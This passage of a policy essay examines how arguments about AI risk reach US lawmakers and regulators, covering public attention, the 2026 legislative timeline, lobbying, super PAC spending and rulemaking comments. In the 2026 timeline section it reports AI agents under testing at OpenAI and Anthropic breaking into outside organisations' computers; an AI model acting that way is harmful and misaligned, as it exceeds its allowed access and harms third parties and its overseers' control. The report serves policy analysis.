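| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| AI and economic innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| AI and ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| AI and international competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

The public therefore seems to have led Congress's attention to AI, though the effect was small in absolute terms. The 22.4% increase amounted to about one and a half extra messages a week from the whole of Congress. Congress's effect on the public was only 2.4%.

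The public had no clear influence on how much Congress talked about ethics, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. The people in the sample were also unusual. Only about 5% of their messages mentioned ethics, while 19% mentioned innovation, so many of them were probably enthusiasts for the technology. Schiff also warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, since the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same news.

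By one account, Barberá, Casas and colleagues found no sign that the general public leads Congress's priorities across 100 topics. They themselves conclude that legislators are more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it. Both descriptions could be accurate if members of Congress mostly follow the minority who pay close attention, as state legislators seem to do. For AI-risk advocates, a few hundred informed and persistent constituents might then be more useful than a slight shift in national opinion.

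All these studies measure what politicians talk about, not what they vote for.

Official documents give a better idea of what enters a government's reasoning. For his 2023 study, Schiff read 63 US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and recorded which events they mentioned. Forty documents mentioned at least one event involving technical progress, business or military competition, and only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Nearly 96% of the events in the documents were of the first kind.

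The documents hardly mentioned the wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes that the press had covered, or the public warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They often called for public participation, but most of their specific recommendations were to involve experts from industry or government. Schiff did all the coding himself. The documents also came mostly from the executive branch, so members of Congress may have thought differently. Still, the study suggests that officials can know about an event without treating it as a reason to act.

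### When does a disaster lead to a law?

According to Schiff, the political scientist Thomas Birkland and a colleague define focusing events as events that are sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and limited to a particular place. Birkland argued that such an event is more likely to change policy when organised groups already want a change and can use the event as evidence. Without such groups, attention tends to fade as the damage disappears from view.

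Oil spills are one of his examples. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The spill made further delay much harder to defend, even though it provided no new theory of liability.

An AI system that breaks into a company's computers fits only part of Birkland's definition. The event is sudden and harmful, but the damage isn't concentrated in one area, such as a polluted coastline, whose representative has to answer for it. The definition also requires events to be rare, so such incidents would fit it less well if they became common, and the tenth might get less attention than the first. Organised groups concerned with AI are ready to use an incident, which on Birkland's account makes a lasting response more likely.

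Attention to AI has faded before. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes how Senate Democrats formed a working group and consulted technology leaders three years earlier. In 2024 the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and safeguards for it. President Biden's administration had also asked Congress for legislation. In 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, complained that there had not been enough progress since.

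### The order of events in 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered a cyberattack. On 20 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, which it was testing at the time. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies disclosed further incidents in September.

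The table sets the main political responses beside those disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with the July disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Members of a House subcommittee discuss their fears about AI | None, it came earlier |
| May to 6 July | Illinois passes and signs a law requiring AI safety audits | None, it came earlier |
| June | A House member introduces the FRONTIER Act on AI safety | None at first, but the incidents may have influenced later changes |
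| September | Senator Hawley plans an investigation of OpenAI | Caused by them |
| September | Senators from both parties negotiate a safety bill | Possibly hastened by them |
| September | California enacts two laws on independent assessment and AI auditors | Unclear |
| 29 September | The Senate talks have stalled | |
| November | House members from both parties form an AI safety caucus | Possibly hastened by them |
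| Early December | Congress has still not agreed on the main elements of a law | |

### What came before the incidents

Members of Congress were already alarmed in April. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable of a House Oversight subcommittee at which Rep. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether people "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could apparently defeat computer security. A company's description of its model's abilities had therefore attracted attention without a disaster.

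But the members did not agree on what the problem was. One worried about chatbots handling sensitive government data, another about fake pornographic images, and another about AI systems refusing to let soldiers use lethal force. Others raised energy use or asked how their districts could attract AI companies. In Kingdon's terms, they had several problems and no shared proposal, so it is unsurprising that the meeting did not immediately lead to a law.

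On 3 February, an Illinois state senator introduced the AI Safety Measures Act, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026). The text that became law was in a different bill, SB 315, which began in January 2025 as a measure on predatory loans. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that senators replaced that bill's entire text.

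The old bill had passed a committee before it stalled in 2025. The new version moved quickly, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the replacement text on 11 May. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure.

Legislators could move this fast partly because they had existing laws to work from. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that they modelled the Illinois law on ones that California and New York had adopted in late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which removed one likely obstacle. Illinois added its own requirement that the largest developers pay for an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor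 Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

Earlier events may have helped. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited Mythos, what he called the first mass shooting inspired by AI, and the use of AI in an attack on a water utility. He gave these reasons publicly after the law had passed, so they don't show what persuaded his colleagues in May.

The law also shows the limits of a proposal that is easy to adopt. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan. A company could follow a poor plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model. He wanted a later law to let outsiders judge the risk itself.

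### What the incidents caused

The clearest effect of the Hugging Face attack was Senator Hawley's investigation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October.

The incidents probably also influenced the content of some bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set standards for using agents securely. These bills closely match the incidents, but that is weaker evidence than Hawley's letter, because legislators had reasons to worry about AI and hacking as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos.

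The cause of the Senate talks is less clear. People with knowledge of the negotiations said the bill was mainly a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. If they were right, a public warning from an insider did more than the July attack to start this bill. But the warning may have had this effect only because the incidents had made it more believable. Congress is also usually away from Washington in August, which could explain why little happened until September.

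His resignation was also a strong cue, because someone who gives up a job to make a claim seems to have little to gain from it. Reports of the talks can't show whether senators responded to his reasons or to his resignation.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. They were probably using existing ideas, since they are unlikely to have worked out a whole federal law in the few days after the resignation. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, besides the duty to take reasonable steps against harm, the draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

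Nineteen days after the first report, Everett and Gold wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the November election. President Trump's opposition was one obstacle, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had noted on 15 September. Legislators also disagreed about whether to override state laws, and still did in December. The incidents and the resignation made officials want to act, but did not remove either obstacle.

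It is hardest to tell whether the incidents influenced California's two laws. After the July disclosures, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. But a bill that reaches a governor in September has usually been in progress for months, so the incidents could at most have helped near the end.

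The FRONTIER Act had a similar head start, since Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and allow the commerce secretary to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic colleague was rewriting the bill in November to require more incident reporting, and might proceed without Obernolte. The incidents and the Democrats' election victory are both plausible reasons for the change.

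### The election and the voters' priorities

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In Kingdon's account, an election like this can give advocates an opportunity to push for new policy even if the problem itself hasn't changed.

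However, the poll combined two quite different concerns. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. No bill on catastrophic risk had got that far.

This resembles Schiff's finding that Congress responded more clearly to public messages about AI's economic effects than to those about ethics. The comparison is loose because the bill covers much more than AI, and some of its supporters care mainly about permits. But advocates should not assume that voters who are angry about AI want legislators to work on the risk of human extinction.

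The new majority cannot make law alone. Overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

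Hickenlooper had proposed a select committee to bring work on AI together, a change that Baumgartner and Jones would consider important. Cruz opposed it, saying that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense". Some Democrats who were about to lead committees were lobbying against a similar idea in the House. Members of both parties agreed that the subject was urgent, but they were still defending their control of it.

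By early December, nearly five months after the Hugging Face disclosure, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found several bills and drafts in circulation but no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. That is too soon to conclude that the incidents failed to change federal policy, because the *Exxon Valdez* law passed more than a year after the spill.

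### Having a proposal ready

A security scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in late October led to faster progress by increasing fears that advanced AI chips were reaching China. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties then tried to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill, using provisions from several bills already before Congress. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions.

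Supporters of the export limits had two advantages over the senators negotiating on AI safety. Their text was largely written, and they could attach it to the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. China was also a more familiar threat than an AI system that escapes human control, so the ready text may not have mattered most. The export limits were not yet law at the start of December either.

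AI-risk advocates can draft bills before the next incident, even though they cannot choose when it happens. Some have started, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft that turned its June policy proposals into legal text. Legislators in a hurry may not have a second draft to compare it with, so independent groups would need to prepare their own, including provisions on state laws and on who may halt a model, early enough for critics to find mistakes.

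## Do money and organised interests outweigh argument?

Anthropic gave members of Congress a finished bill on AI safety, which few of the groups that warn about AI could afford to draft. People who think organised interests decide policy would cite facts like this first. A company can keep specialists in Washington for years, and its lobbyists know which office is about to amend which bill. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) put the cost of lobbying Congress at over a billion dollars a year, more than interest groups then spent on congressional campaigns.

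Money could outweigh argument even without bribery. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes Matt Yglesias's summary of an argument by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In his account, legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and soon rely on lobbyists for expertise, contacts and publicity. Because lobbyists offer more help on some issues than others, legislators drift towards the ones that wealthy groups also care about, without having to vote against their beliefs. Even an excellent argument may therefore go unread if it has no rich backers.

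How far money outweighs argument depends on how it is used. It could buy votes or meetings, or pay for work that a legislator already wants to do, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Buying votes

Hall and Deardorff judged the evidence that campaign contributions buy legislators' votes "at best mixed". Groups give most to legislators who vote with them, but they would also do that if they were just helping their friends win re-election.

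Hall and Deardorff describe a careful study by Thomas Stratmann of when farm groups made donations. The groups gave money shortly before important votes on farm bills, and again afterwards to selected legislators. He estimated that a vote cost them only about $180 in extra donations in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff found this hard to believe, since almost anyone could afford a vote at that price. It is also unclear what would enforce such a deal, because neither side can go to court if the other breaks it.

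These studies mostly concern small donations directly to candidates. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed independent groups to spend unlimited sums on elections, and a legislator might respond very differently to the threat of an $8 million advertising campaign.

### Buying access

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get meetings more easily. In summer 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked to meet 191 members of the House to win support for a bill to ban a chemical. All the members were from the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns were ready to attend.

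The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar politics and randomly chose one office in each group. CREDO told that office by email that the visitors were "local campaign donors", and told the other two that they were "local constituents". Both descriptions were true. CREDO did not name the visitors or suggest that they had given money to the legislator it was emailing.

| Most senior person who met the visitors | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | p-value |
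|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they were more than three times as likely to meet someone senior. There were only 12 senior meetings for donors and 7 for constituents, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. A few words in an email are a much weaker signal than a large cheque from someone the legislator knows.

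The experiment provides little evidence on whether these meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in the two experimental groups, and Congress never voted on it. Some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the advocacy group was serious about the bill. Whatever the reason, a group without donors can't get the same advantage by improving its argument. Its members would more often explain their case to a junior employee who has little say over policy.

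### Doing the work for an ally

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator has limited staff time and cares about many issues, so a lobbyist who supplies research, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes lets her do more on an issue where they already agree.

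Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 20 of them on AI. If a lobbyist's help simply saves the office 10 hours, the office may spend only two of them on AI and the other eight on everything else. Lobbyists do better to offer help that depends on the office's own effort, which works like a matching grant:

work on AI = office's hours on AI × (1 + lobbyist's hours per office hour)

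If a lobbyist provides one hour of help for each hour the office spends on AI, 20 hours of staff time produce 40 hours of work. Because each staff hour now produces twice as much, the legislator may move five more hours to AI. That produces 50 hours of work on AI and leaves 75 hours of staff time for her other issues. These invented figures show how a lobbyist can change what an office does without changing anyone's opinion.

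The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with power over a committee's agenda, and leave opponents alone. It also helps explain why the northern lobbyists' reports had no detectable effect. The lobbyists did not target allies, so many of the legislators they wrote to probably did not want to work on the subject.

Groups with little money can offer this kind of help too. Hall and Deardorff point out that legislators regularly meet think tanks and public interest groups that give nothing to campaigns, because their research is useful. An AI-safety group with one good lawyer could therefore be very useful to a sympathetic senator. But the theory assumes she is already sympathetic, and argument could still have helped make her so.

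In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi studied whether clients pay lobbyists for their expertise or their connections. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to move to the new subject as well, whereas lobbyists who mainly sold expertise would be expected to stay with the same subject for years. Politicians of both parties did listen to some experts, but connections raised lobbyists' earnings more consistently than expertise did. The information lobbyists provide may still have value. A politician may find a fact more useful from someone she has trusted for ten years, and clients may be paying for that trust.

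### Why the richer side often fails to win

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested whether the side with more money usually wins. They followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington. Each side's resources only weakly predicted the outcome, and in most cases policy stayed as it was.

That result counts against the view that Congress is simply for sale, but money could still matter in several ways. Existing policy is partly the product of earlier lobbying. An industry that won favourable rules twenty years ago can now win by doing nothing, and a study of current disputes would record little change and little effect of money. Wealthy groups also oppose each other, as chipmakers and defence hawks do over exports to China, so their spending may cancel out. Finally, a sample of issues that lobbyists work on leaves out those that never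 attract a lobbyist, and Lessig worries about this kind of neglect.

Spending may also look ineffective because groups spend most when they expect to lose. Kalla and Broockman warn that if donors give mainly to legislators whose support is in doubt, donations could work and still be uncorrelated with support.

For AI-risk advocates, the finding about the status quo probably matters more than the one about money. Even if they matched the industry's budget, they would still have the harder task, because they are asking for new laws and their opponents mostly need to block them.

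### Two California bills

Two California bills on catastrophic risk from AI allow an unusually close comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and the legislature passed them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; strictest duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
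| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and follow a written safety plan | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
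| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Both bills also protected employees who report dangers. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a company's judgement that its model was safe enough, whereas SB 53 mostly makes the company explain that judgement in public. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

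Supporters of SB 1047 included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. After some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it. Opponents said that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly and that the federal government should set safety rules.

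In his veto message, Newsom said that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was doing anything risky. He then asked a group of experts to advise him. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group's 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas.

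If better argument explains the different outcome, SB 53 should have answered Newsom's objections, but it did so only in part. The new law uses the same computing threshold, and its strictest duties depend on a company's revenue, so it too could miss a small but dangerous model. Newsom was arguably consistent, because a crude threshold does less damage when it determines who must publish a document than who may face heavy fines. Still, this suggests that the size of the burden mattered more to him than the threshold he criticised.

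The coalition also changed, with Anthropic endorsing SB 53 outright. OpenAI still had reservations and asked Newsom to let companies meet California's rules through federal or European commitments. Trade groups continued to object to state regulation. Newsom also had a report from his own advisers, which gave him a respectable reason to sign.

The bill's narrower scope seems the best explanation for Newsom's change of mind, partly because it also helps explain the new coalition. Companies that already published safety plans had less to fear from a law requiring such plans. But the experts' report may have shown Wiener which provisions could survive, in which case reasoning would have influenced the law. Newsom may also have changed his mind because federal action looked less likely, or because AI had advanced during the year. Comparing two bills isn't enough to separate these causes.

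The legislature passed SB 1047 despite industry opposition, so opponents had only the governor left to persuade. He vetoed the bill, although nobody has shown that lobbying caused his veto. Getting a law signed meant accepting one without audits, and advocates have to judge whether such a law is a first step or a substitute for a stronger one. California added a system of independent assessment in 2026, so this law seems to have been a first step.

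### Congress becomes more sceptical in 2024

Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in May 2024 that large technology companies, start-ups and investors were spending millions of dollars to convince Washington that fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown. He concluded that the campaign was working. Groups worried about extreme risk had been prominent in the debate a year earlier, but members of Congress were becoming more sceptical of them.

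As well as spending money, the lobbyists argued that the evidence for catastrophe was speculative, that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition, and that restrictions would help China. Some of these points deserve an answer whoever makes them. For example, a licence that costs millions could shut out a small competitor. The money may have mattered mainly because it ensured that legislators heard these points often, from people they knew.

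The size of the lobbyists' effect is also uncertain. Legislators may have become less worried because a year had passed since the first warnings without a disaster. The account relies on a journalist's reporting, and nobody measured members' beliefs before and after they met lobbyists. Whatever effect the lobbying had, members of both parties were alarmed again by April 2026.

### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

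Both sides then turned to elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Public First followed a few months later to support candidates who favoured stronger safeguards. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First.

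The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published shortly after the November election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
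| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Other totals are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The groups also spent elsewhere, such as on the race for governor of Florida, which probably explains part of the gap. Counting Anthropic's donations as election spending could also be misleading. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says the company gave half of the $80 million that Public First's associated organisation had raised before the election, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections.

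Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help, so its higher win rate (about 85%, against about 59% for Public First) doesn't show that it had more influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows how misleading win rates can be, using the example of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates.

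AI groups largely avoided close races in November. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception came late, when two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

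*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes a national swing that also carried Democrats to victory in Texas, where Republicans had usually been safe. Graham's defeat may therefore not show that the public rejected the AI industry. Without AI money, Graham might still have lost, perhaps by more. The swing also hurt Public First, which had supported several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

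### What the Bores race showed

The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second despite the nearly two-to-one spending in his favour, which is evidence against any simple theory that money wins elections.

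Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group's spending may have been meant to warn other legislators that writing an AI law would make them targets. If the warning works, the group may not need to spend anything on the next race, and a study of campaign spending would miss the effect. Kalla and Broockman compare this mistake to judging how guns help robbers by counting only robberies in which someone fires a gun.

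The warning seems to have lost some of its force. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the Bores campaign. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, predicted that members would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He favours regulation and so had reason to hope for this, but two thirds of voters in an exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good.

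The advertisements contained little argument about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Gold notes that an early advertisement for Gober didn't mention AI directly. A voter could have chosen either man without learning anything about his views on AI, so his victory wouldn't show which side had the better case.

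Winning candidates may not do what their backers want either. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after the group had spent more than $2 million supporting him. The group may still find it easier to get a meeting with them, which the CREDO experiment suggests has some value.

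Public First's clearest gain was helping to elect people who needed no persuading, including Wiener, who wrote the two California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Both know how to write such a law and would be natural choices for a safety group to support with research and drafting. But a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won at least 56 seats, so a safety bill could need up to four Republican votes even if every Democrat backed it.

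## Do regulators weigh arguments more carefully than legislators?

An AI safety bill may need Republican votes in the Senate, but an agency carrying out an existing law needs no votes. Its staff don't stand for election, they often know the subject well, and US law makes them publish reasons that a court can reject. Regulators therefore have more reason than legislators to take arguments seriously. Research on one large agency suggests that it answers detailed technical arguments at length. But regulated companies write most of those arguments, and regulators, like legislators, use shortcuts.

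### How a US agency makes a rule

Suppose Congress passed the AI testing bill and left the Commerce Department to decide who counts as an independent evaluator. The department would probably use notice-and-comment rulemaking, which *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) describes as the main way US agencies now act. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps of this process.

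If the department's proposed rule was important enough, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs would review it first. The department would then publish the proposal and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone could send comments, usually for a month or two. An AI company might object that the definition excludes every firm with the right skills, and a safety group might object that it lets companies hire their own investors. After considering the comments, the department would publish a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant ones.

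Opponents can then sue. Judges can reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that don't fit its evidence. The Supreme Court did this in 1983, after regulators dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court pointed out that the problem with the belts was no reason to give up on airbags, and that the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone.

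A court can overturn an agency's decision for bad reasoning, which it cannot do to a senator's vote. But the agency only has to give a defensible reason, and it can do that without changing its mind. Its staff may have worked on a proposal for years before they see a comment, and its lawyers are good at writing replies. The Danish councillors became more biased when they had to justify their answers, and agency staff could too. Unlike the councillors, though, agency staff have to expect a hostile lawyer to check their work.

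### Putting a number on the benefits

Presidents have also ordered agencies to write a regulatory impact analysis for each major rule. Greenstone (2010), in *Effective Regulation through Credible Cost-Benefit Analysis*, gives the basic calculation:

expected net benefit = expected benefits − costs

To compare costs and benefits, analysts convert everything into money, including lives saved and illnesses prevented. Greenstone notes that some critics find this cold-hearted and impossible, but the analysis makes some shortcuts harder to use. An official alarmed by one terrible accident has to estimate how many accidents a rule would prevent, and an official who dislikes regulation has to count the benefits.

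The calculation is much less help with extreme AI risk. Suppose that outside audits cost $500 million a year and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The audits would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least:

$500 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

These figures are invented. An analyst who thinks audits reduce the chance by 1 in 1,000 will value them at twenty times their cost, while one who thinks the reduction is 1 in a million will value them at 2% of their cost. Nobody has data that could show which analyst is right, but the calculation would at least make clear what they disagree about.

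*What's the Evidence on Evidence-Based Policy?* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2015) points out that agencies don't have to base these analyses on research. *Public policy's bibliography* (Desmarais and Hird, 2014) examined the scientific citations in 104 analyses from 2008 to 2012. Some agencies used science extensively, but the amount varied a lot. Part of the variation may reflect how much research exists on each subject. Some citations may also be symbolic, like some of the research language in bills.

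### Whose comments change rules?

Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Agencies also find some requests easier to grant than others. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy.

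*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared detailed comments with mass campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send the same message. The study covered the 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made under President Obama, and a sample of 417 comments on those rules from companies and other organisations.

The researchers measured success by how often the final rule matched what the commenter wanted on five features, such as how many companies the rule covered and how strict its limits were. Campaigns rarely went into such detail, so the researchers compared each campaign's general demand with several features at once. The figures below are from Balla and colleagues' working paper.

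| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the EPA's published responses | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average match with the final rule | 26% | 42% |
| Most common source | Groups that favour strict rules (68%) | Regulated companies and industries (81%) |

The EPA therefore acknowledged most campaigns but gave the organisations' comments much more attention. A gap in mentions remained, at about 11 to 3, after the researchers allowed for each comment's length and sender. But a mention doesn't show that the EPA accepted the comment's argument. It mentioned one comment from a New Hampshire electricity company 154 times and could have disagreed every time.

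The number of people who took part in a campaign had no measurable effect on the EPA's attention or on the final rule. This fits the Supreme Court's holding that an agency's failure to consider a comment matters only if the comment is significant enough, since extra copies of the same short email add no new points for the agency to consider.

Detailed comments may have succeeded more often because of who sent them. Companies sent most of the detailed comments, while environmental groups organised most of the mass campaigns. Once the researchers controlled for this, the advantage of detailed comments was no longer statistically significant. Among mass campaigns, the final rule matched what regulated industries asked for 39% of the time, compared with 16% for groups that favoured strict rules. The researchers had expected the opposite from Obama's EPA. None of these figures shows that a comment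 caused a change, because the agency may have been planning it anyway.

Businesses can pay engineers and lawyers to find real faults in a proposal, so some of their success may be due to better arguments. But some may be due to their ability to afford lawsuits, and neither study can separate these explanations. Businesses also do well at the White House review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules and found that a rule was more likely to change during the review when only business groups lobbied, but found no such pattern when only public interest groups did.

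Mass campaigns have sometimes been useful. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to let internet providers charge more for faster access. A huge number of public comments opposed the rule, and the commission changed it in line with them. In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported a proposed rule on water pollution. About 90% of the comments had come from campaigns. The EPA already wanted the rule, so it used the comments to defend its position.

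An AI-safety group that wants to influence a rule should therefore probably spend its time on one expert comment that proposes specific alternative text. Working with partners could also help. In the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies change rules more for coalitions that include different kinds of organisation. Writing the comment with engineers and a consumer organisation may also reduce mistakes.

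### The cost of preventing one cancer

Some of the best-known evidence that regulators use shortcuts comes from Superfund, the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. Economists judge a clean-up by its cost for each case of cancer it is likely to prevent:

cost per case = cost of the clean-up ÷ expected cases prevented

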